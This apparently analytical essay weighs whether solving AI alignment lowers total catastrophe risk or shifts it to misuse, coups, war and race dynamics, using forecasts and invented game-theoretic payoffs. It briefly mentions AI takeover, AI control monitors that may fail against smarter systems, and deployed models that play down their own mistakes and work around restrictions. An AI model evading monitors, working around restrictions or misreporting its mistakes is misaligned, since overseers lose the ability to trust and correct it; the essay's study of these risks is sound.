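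Nielsen also describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. According to a historian he quotes, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Its leaders wanted to cause an apocalypse but weren't competent enough, and he fears that superintelligence would make such a group capable of it.

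The danger would remain even if users meant well, because useful discoveries are often closely related to dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and helped lead to nuclear weapons.

The best evidence that alignment work has sped up AI is training on human feedback, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but Nielsen says the technique made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to welcome it. ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history and helped start a race to superintelligence. When Christiano wrote about the technique's effects in 2023, people in AI safety still disagreed about whether it had done more good than harm.

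This history is good evidence that an alignment technique can help sell AI, but it doesn't show how much time the technique saved. ChatGPT also needed a capable underlying model, and its developer had a strong commercial reason to find a way to make it polite.

If developers would build superintelligence anyway, alignment research only changes when it arrives. Suppose each extra year of preparation cuts the other dangers by a tenth. If alignment work brought superintelligence forward by two years, the 12.5% remaining risk in the first example would rise to about 15%. Superintelligence would have to arrive more than eight years sooner to bring the total back to 30%. The one-tenth rate is invented, but the example suggests that acceleration alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit of solving alignment. Acceleration matters much more if the research improves products without solving alignment,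 because the world then has less time to prepare and still faces the risk of takeover.

The comparison would also change if companies would never deploy superintelligence without solving alignment. Alignment research would then expose the world to dangers it might otherwise have avoided. But companies seem unlikely to wait for a solution, because they already sell models that play down their own mistakes and work around restrictions.

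Nielsen advises researchers to leave alignment to the market. He argues that companies will pay for it because they need it, so one more person does more good working on governance or on defences outside the companies. He also fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. The first claim weakens the second, because if companies would easily have hired someone else, a researcher who joins one adds little safety but also does little harm. His fear is more plausible for the early work on human feedback, because that work began before there was a large market for it.

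Nielsen also discusses an objection from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its goals will decide nearly everything, so alignment has to be the priority. Nielsen replies that alignment is still only part of making superintelligence safe. He thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely, while bringing superintelligence closer.

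Another reply is that owners could tell an aligned superintelligence not to develop technologies that institutions can't handle. People can sometimes see such dangers early. Scientists who had been working towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones, publicly gave up the work after concluding that immune systems might not recognise the bacteria. But every owner would have to give the order. Nielsen expects armies and some open-source groups to refuse such limits, which leaves the problem Herd describes, the spread of AI to more and more owners.

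### Does shared fear help rivals cooperate?

Suppose two equally matched countries can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6 from the shared benefits of slower progress. If only one races, it gets 8 and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of getting 8 but loses 1 by competing, so its expected payoff is 3.

Now add a 20% chance that any race ends with people losing control of the AI, which would be worth −10 to both countries. All these figures are invented.

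| What the countries do | AI certain to obey | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 8 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4.4 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 3 each | 0.4 each |

As in the simpler race example in the section on war, a country that trusts its rival holds back when the AI might disobey (6 is more than 4.4) but races when the AI is certain to obey (8 is more than 6). If it expects its rival to race, it races in both cases.

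Solving alignment makes mutual restraint harder to sustain but makes a race less harmful. In this example, a solution gains each country 2.6 if both would have raced anyway, and loses each 3 if fear would have made both hold back. It therefore leaves them worse off on average only if fear had more than about a 46% chance of making both hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller model, in which a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If two equally matched countries are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable in the model when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a country to pause while its rival raced, losing control would have to be nearly nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.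 As the danger of losing control shrinks, both countries eventually do better by racing.

Roussel and colleagues cite what followed the expert warnings of 2023 as evidence that fear changes policy. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. But these measures are much weaker than a pause.

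Public support for a pause is also conditional. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A technical solution to alignment would meet much of that condition, though it wouldn't determine who controls the superintelligence.

Fear may not be enough to stop a race anyway. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a disaster hits every competitor equally, yet each still cuts safety to improve its chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build its own.

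Rivals with aligned AI would also still share some dangers. *Against racing to AGI* lists five catastrophic risks and argues that alignment by itself removes only takeover by misaligned AI. Two of the others, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control, could ruin even the winner of a race. These fears may restrain leaders less than the fear of rogue AI does, because a leader can hope to win a war or to be the one who ends up in charge. The risk that terrorists could make a pathogen seems a better basis for cooperation, since neither government could expect to gain from it.

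A race with no shared danger isn't always bad. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who both choose fast, unsafe development do better than two who both choose safety, unless the maximum risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. If the risks of misuse, coups and war were negligible, solving alignment would mostly let everyone enjoy AI's benefits sooner.

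The worst case in the table comes from mistakenly believing that alignment is solved. Both countries race as if the AI were certain to obey, but still face the 20% risk, and end up with 0.4 each. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success could make governments and companies complacent in this way. They compare this complacency to the way states treat nuclear deterrence as permanent because it hasn't failed yet.

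### Can researchers limit the side effects?

Researchers can choose work that is less useful to people who would misuse AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose "worst-case AI safety", which is research on methods that make takeover less likely without giving anyone fine control over what an AI does. They suggest work on robustness and on AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to stop an AI from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad. They also want alignment papers to include ways someone could misuse the technique, and safety tests to cover misuse by developers and by anyone who steals the model.

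These methods can't fully replace alignment. Monitoring may fail against an AI much cleverer than its monitors, and fine control also lets developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. But several measures outside the laboratory should reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse, including independent risk assessments before release and anything that slows the race. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it helps independent safety researchers as well as terrorists.

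Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. This is a useful question, though the answer can depend on who can use the results. A test for secret loyalties would mostly strengthen the companies if they alone could run it, but would help protect everyone else if outside auditors could run it too.

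## Do authors expect total risk to shrink or to move elsewhere?

Reliable AI could make misuse, coups and wars more likely, but it could also help prevent them. It could warn a president that a planned attack will fail, find flaws in a power grid's software before criminals do, check whether a rival is keeping to a treaty, or show voters what a new law would do to them. An AI that might lie would be far less useful for these tasks. If this help outweighs the harm, solving alignment lowers the total risk by more than the formula n/(1 − m) gives.

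### What could aligned AI fix?

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a race to attack first. In the discussion of the essay, a reader pointed out that everyone in the race would have a superhuman adviser. If fighting over AI would probably end in disaster, and the typical participant would do better by cooperating, every leader's AI would tell them so unless ordered not to. Herd agreed about the advice but wasn't sure that cooperation would be better for the typical participant. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest adviser would tell each player to attack. Good advice would then prevent war only if the advisers could also find an agreement that the players had reason to keep.

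Aligned AI might also leave less to fight about. Another of Herd's readers suggested a scheme for sharing the gains from AI while they grow very fast. As an invented example, suppose the gains are so large that the second half is worth only a tenth as much to a government as the first. An equal share is then worth 1, taking everything is worth 1.1, and losing everything is worth 0, so the government should attack only if it is more than 91% sure of winning. That would restrain leaders who want their countries to be rich and safe, but not those who want to rule other countries. Herd thought such a scheme could keep the peace among a few owners of AGI, who could then stop it from spreading, but he didn't think it would work once "teenagers and other malcontents" had AGI too.

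Nielsen fears that superintelligence will uncover cheap ways to kill nearly everyone. He thinks the best reply to this fear is that people will deal with new dangers as they always have, through police, laws and controls on equipment, and that superintelligence will help. On this view, for every problem like leaded petrol, institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of other innovations. People in 5000 BCE might have expected ruin if they had heard that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, but their descendants developed the rule of law and democracy.

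Nielsen expects this approach to work for a while and then fail as discoveries outpace institutions. Even experts can misjudge a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Who gets the help, and does it come in time?

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay from late 2025, the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that intent alignment was basically happening already. He listed problems that people should work on next, including bioterrorism, factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, and preventing anyone from becoming "God-Emperor Forever". Readers disputed his optimism about alignment, and one complained that models kept inventing quotations. The unintended actions that Anthropic reported in 2026 are also evidence against that optimism. But his list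 is still useful for considering what would remain if he were right.

One reader replied that most of the list would solve itself. The reader thought people would want an AI that served what they would choose on reflection, and that an intent-aligned superintelligence could work out how to build one. That AI would end factory farming if people would reject it on reflection. If they wouldn't, opponents of factory farming would have a political problem, like a party without enough votes to pass a law. Garriga-Alonso answered that many people won't want to change at all, that the animals would certainly object, and that giving everyone an unrestricted AI could still lead to a terrible pathogen.

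The reader's argument implies that the danger would mostly move into politics, where coups and tyranny already are. The reader's remedies were also political, including public rules for how models behave, better security against employees who tamper with training, and eventual public ownership of AGI. The reader also wanted AI company staff to use their bargaining power before automation makes their work less valuable.

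*Alignment to Evil* similarly argues that solving alignment lets the organisation building superintelligence choose the AI's goals, and that unless the organisation is committed to the common good, it will choose what its own members like and everyone else will lose out.

Even a well-meaning owner of a superintelligence might not know what to ask for. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, and treats this as separate from whether it would want to obey. Ants that could give people orders might ask for sugar beside the nest, but they couldn't ask anyone to reroute a planned road, because they don't know what a road is. A government that asks a superintelligence for lasting peace may understand its options as poorly as the ants do. The government would then be relying on the AI's judgement as well as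 its obedience.

Help from an aligned superintelligence might also come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the Forethought paper that rejects an all-or-nothing view of alignment, considers whether people can leave most new problems for such a system to solve. William MacAskill, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that they can in many cases but not all. The paper's scenario has AI producing at least a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions make decisions no faster than they do now. If the past century had gone by at that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the crisis, thought a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to much riskier decisions.

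AI advice could speed up some decisions, but MacAskill expects companies to adopt it well before governments do. Governments worry more about data privacy, have slower purchasing processes, and need the public to accept AI's role in governing. Regulators could therefore have worse advice than the companies they regulate.

Suppose the other dangers carry a 2% risk in each of ten years, or about 18% in total, and AI advice halves the yearly risk once governments adopt it. Immediate adoption cuts the total to about 10%, while adoption after five years cuts it only to 14%. If all the risk falls in the first five years, adopting the advice after that doesn't reduce it. Some early mistakes would also prevent later help. For example, a superintelligence that obeys a dictator won't help anyone remove him.

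*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) doubts that a superintelligence able to solve humanity's major problems will arrive soon. It therefore rejects the argument that people should accept worse climate change now in the hope that such a system will fix it later. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens the doubt about timing. But it is still risky to let climate change worsen while waiting for a solution that might not come.

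### Who expects most of the risk to go?

Nate Soares comes closest to saying outright that total risk would shrink. He treats a superintelligence aligned with humanity's idealised values as a guarantee of utopia, but that isn't a forecast about intent alignment. He hopes that people can use one of the first AGIs to stop others from spreading, then take as long as they need to work out how to give AI good goals. That plan fails if somebody uses the first AGI to take power instead.

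Soares is also fairly optimistic about people. His rough odds imply that if humans never built superintelligence and nobody from outside interfered, there would be about an 82% chance of at least what he calls a "weak utopia", which is still far better than life today. But people can do less damage without superintelligence than with it, so the 82% doesn't show that he would expect a low remaining risk under intent alignment.

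Eliezer Yudkowsky probably belongs in this group because in 2004 he proposed building AI that follows humanity's idealised values, which would leave people little opportunity to misuse it. His view that misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone is weaker evidence. It implies that nearly all the risk he sees comes from misalignment, but, as with Kokotajlo's 70%, that doesn't determine how much risk would remain if alignment were solved.

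The Samotsvety forecasters' numbers suggest that they expect total risk to shrink. Solving alignment would cut their estimate from 38% to about 11%, a fall of more than two-thirds. This is an inference, since the group didn't forecast what would happen after alignment was solved.

### Who expects a large remainder?

Paul Christiano's view is also inferred from his numbers. The breakdown in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* implies that solving alignment would reduce his total from 46% to about 31%. The remainder includes his 15% for failures such as permanent dystopias. Someone discussing the forecast suggested that these failures would come after people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them. If so, the 15% may already account for much of the good that aligned AI could do, and subtracting that benefit again would double-count it.

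MacAskill says more directly that serious dangers would remain, but he doesn't say how large they are. He gives a more than 50% chance that some event before 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, and a less than 1% chance that some event will prevent life from Earth from ever reaching the stars. The first figure includes both good events and AI takeover, so it measures neither total risk nor the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. The gap between the two figures does show that he worries much more about who shapes the future than about whether there will be one.

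Garriga-Alonso also expects serious dangers to remain, though he gives no probability. He thinks defenders can already fix most of the weaknesses that hackers use, but he is more worried about biology. He expects economic growth to take care of poverty and disease if power is well distributed after AGI.

Matthew Adelstein's figures would put him in this group by share but not by size, since they leave a risk of just 8%.

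### Does anyone expect little or no gain?

Andrew Critch's figures imply that solving technical alignment would reduce total risk slightly, from 85% to about 77%. This is an inference, but it fits his statement that technical solutions to AI obedience don't address the slow replacement of human industry.

Nielsen (2023) comes closer to expecting no gain in safety, but his claim in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* is about alignment research, not a world that has solved alignment. He argues that even perfectly aligned systems would inevitably lead to unaligned ones. An AI system consists mostly of ideas, and computing keeps getting cheaper, so other people could use the same ideas to build something less safe. Some would do this through incompetence, and others because they disagree about what "safe" means. Vladimir Putin, for example, would choose very different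 limits from Nielsen's.

He described an "alignment dilemma" in which practical alignment work may be the only way to build safe systems, or may bring an almost certain disaster closer while improving the odds only a tiny amount. In 2023 he was torn between these views. By 2025 he was more critical, and compared alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms help, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will eventually get worse.

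The definition of remaining risk assumes that every developer has a working alignment solution and uses it. Incompetence should then no longer produce unaligned systems, but owners with bad aims would still be a danger. Nielsen doesn't say whether that world would be safer than one without a solution, and he dislikes probabilities of doom because they can make people forget that their choices affect the outcome.

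The reader of Herd's who came closest to this group thought it was too early to contribute to projects for building aligned superintelligence. That reader wanted someone to first work out how to stop others from building unaligned systems, and preferred to push for an international treaty. This advice is about what to do first and doesn't imply that solving alignment would bring no benefit. Another reader expected almost any catastrophe to be caused by humans, but didn't expect it to permanently destroy humanity's potential. Herd wasn't sure he wanted to keep helping with alignment until he better understood the consequences.

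Some sceptics think there is little risk to remove or to move. Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction from AI at less than 0.01%, which leaves almost no room for either misalignment or misuse to cause it, though his estimate doesn't cover dictatorships that leave people alive. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is less dismissive. It says existential risk is less pressing than alarmists think, and that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, but that AI companies must eventually deal with existential risk if they want to build superintelligence. Its scepticism is limited to existential risk, and the more urgent risks could include serious misuse.

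### How much worse would the other dangers have to get?

A general formula gives the point at which the side effects of alignment would cancel its benefit. Let T be a forecaster's original total risk, m + n, and let r be the remaining risk if the other dangers stay the same. Suppose that solving alignment multiplies r by k. The new total is then k × r, and there is no reduction at all when:

k = T / r = (m + n)(1 − m) / n

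A k above 1 means solving alignment makes the other dangers worse overall, and a k below 1 means aligned AI prevents more of them than it causes. All the figures in the last three columns are derived.

| Forecast | Total (T) | Remaining risk (r) | k at which the total doesn't fall | k at which the total halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 85% | 77% | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Adelstein | 11% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.65 |
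| Christiano | 46% | 31% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Samotsvety | 38% | 11% | 3.5 | 1.7 |

On Samotsvety's figures, solving alignment would halve the total risk even if it made the other dangers 1.7 times as likely. On Critch's figures, it would halve the total only if aligned AI also prevented about 45% of the other catastrophes. Whether aligned AI helps with other problems therefore matters a great deal if Critch's view is right, while anyone who accepts Samotsvety's figures can be fairly confident of a benefit without knowing the answer.

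Critch's 1.1 makes the gain look more fragile than it is, because when a risk is already very high, even a small proportional increase takes a large change in the world. Raising the risk from 77% to 85% lowers the chance of survival from 23% to 15%, which means losing more than a third of the worlds that would have survived. Samotsvety's 3.5 is uncertain because it depends heavily on the estimate of takeover risk. It would rise to more than 6 if that risk were 34% instead of about 30%.

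These authors don't estimate k. Those who expect aligned AI to give good advice are in effect arguing that k is below 1, while Nielsen and Herd give reasons to think it could be above 1. k may differ between dangers. For instance, AI that patches software could make cyberattacks less harmful, while AI that follows orders could make coups easier.

### What do AI companies say?

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) considers what the company should do if alignment turns out to be easy, hard or impossible. If it is easy, Anthropic expects the main dangers to include deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power, and says structural risks of this kind would probably be among the largest sources of catastrophic risk. It also says that much less would depend on its own work in that case, so it seems to expect total risk to fall as well as to move elsewhere.

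Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives these dangers much more attention in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. After discussing AI that turns against people, he supposes that developers have solved that problem and turns to four others: people using AI for destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the unpredictable effects of very fast change. He includes AI companies among the groups that might seize power.

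Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, is more hopeful about AI as a remedy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he presents AI as a way for society to escape "an increasingly zero-sum world" through better healthcare and broadly shared wealth, which resembles the argument that people have less to fight over when the economy grows. But the essay is mainly about what kind of superintelligence to build. Suleyman treats containing such a system, let alone aligning it, as an open question, and doesn't estimate how much danger would remain if both were achieved. Companies have a commercial reason to emphasise the benefits of their products, so the optimistic parts of these statements deserve more suspicion than the warnings.

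### What if nothing goes terribly wrong?

A future can avoid every catastrophe and still be much worse than it could have been. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that this loss may matter at least as much as the risk of catastrophe. *Better Futures* also suggests that a future's value could be the product of several factors, so that getting one badly wrong ruins the whole. For example, a rich and peaceful civilisation that mistreats billions of digital minds might not be very good overall.

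Suppose there are five such factors and people get each of them 80% right. The future is then worth 0.8⁵, or about 33% of its potential. With the 12.5% remaining risk from the first example, and counting a catastrophe as worth nothing, the expected value is about 29%. Eliminating the remaining risk altogether raises this only to 33%. Getting each factor 90% right raises it to about 52%, even if the risk stays at 12.5%. (The number of factors and the scores are invented.)

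This calculation depends heavily on one's moral view. *Better Futures* calls a view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. Someone less fussy might think that a world where everyone is safe, free and happy already has nearly everything worth having. That person might score each factor at 99%, and avoiding catastrophe would again be their main concern.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also covers decisions that could waste much of the future's value without killing anyone, such as what rights to give digital minds and how to divide resources in space. Aligned AI could help people think through these decisions, but only if they want to hear the answer before they make them. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.
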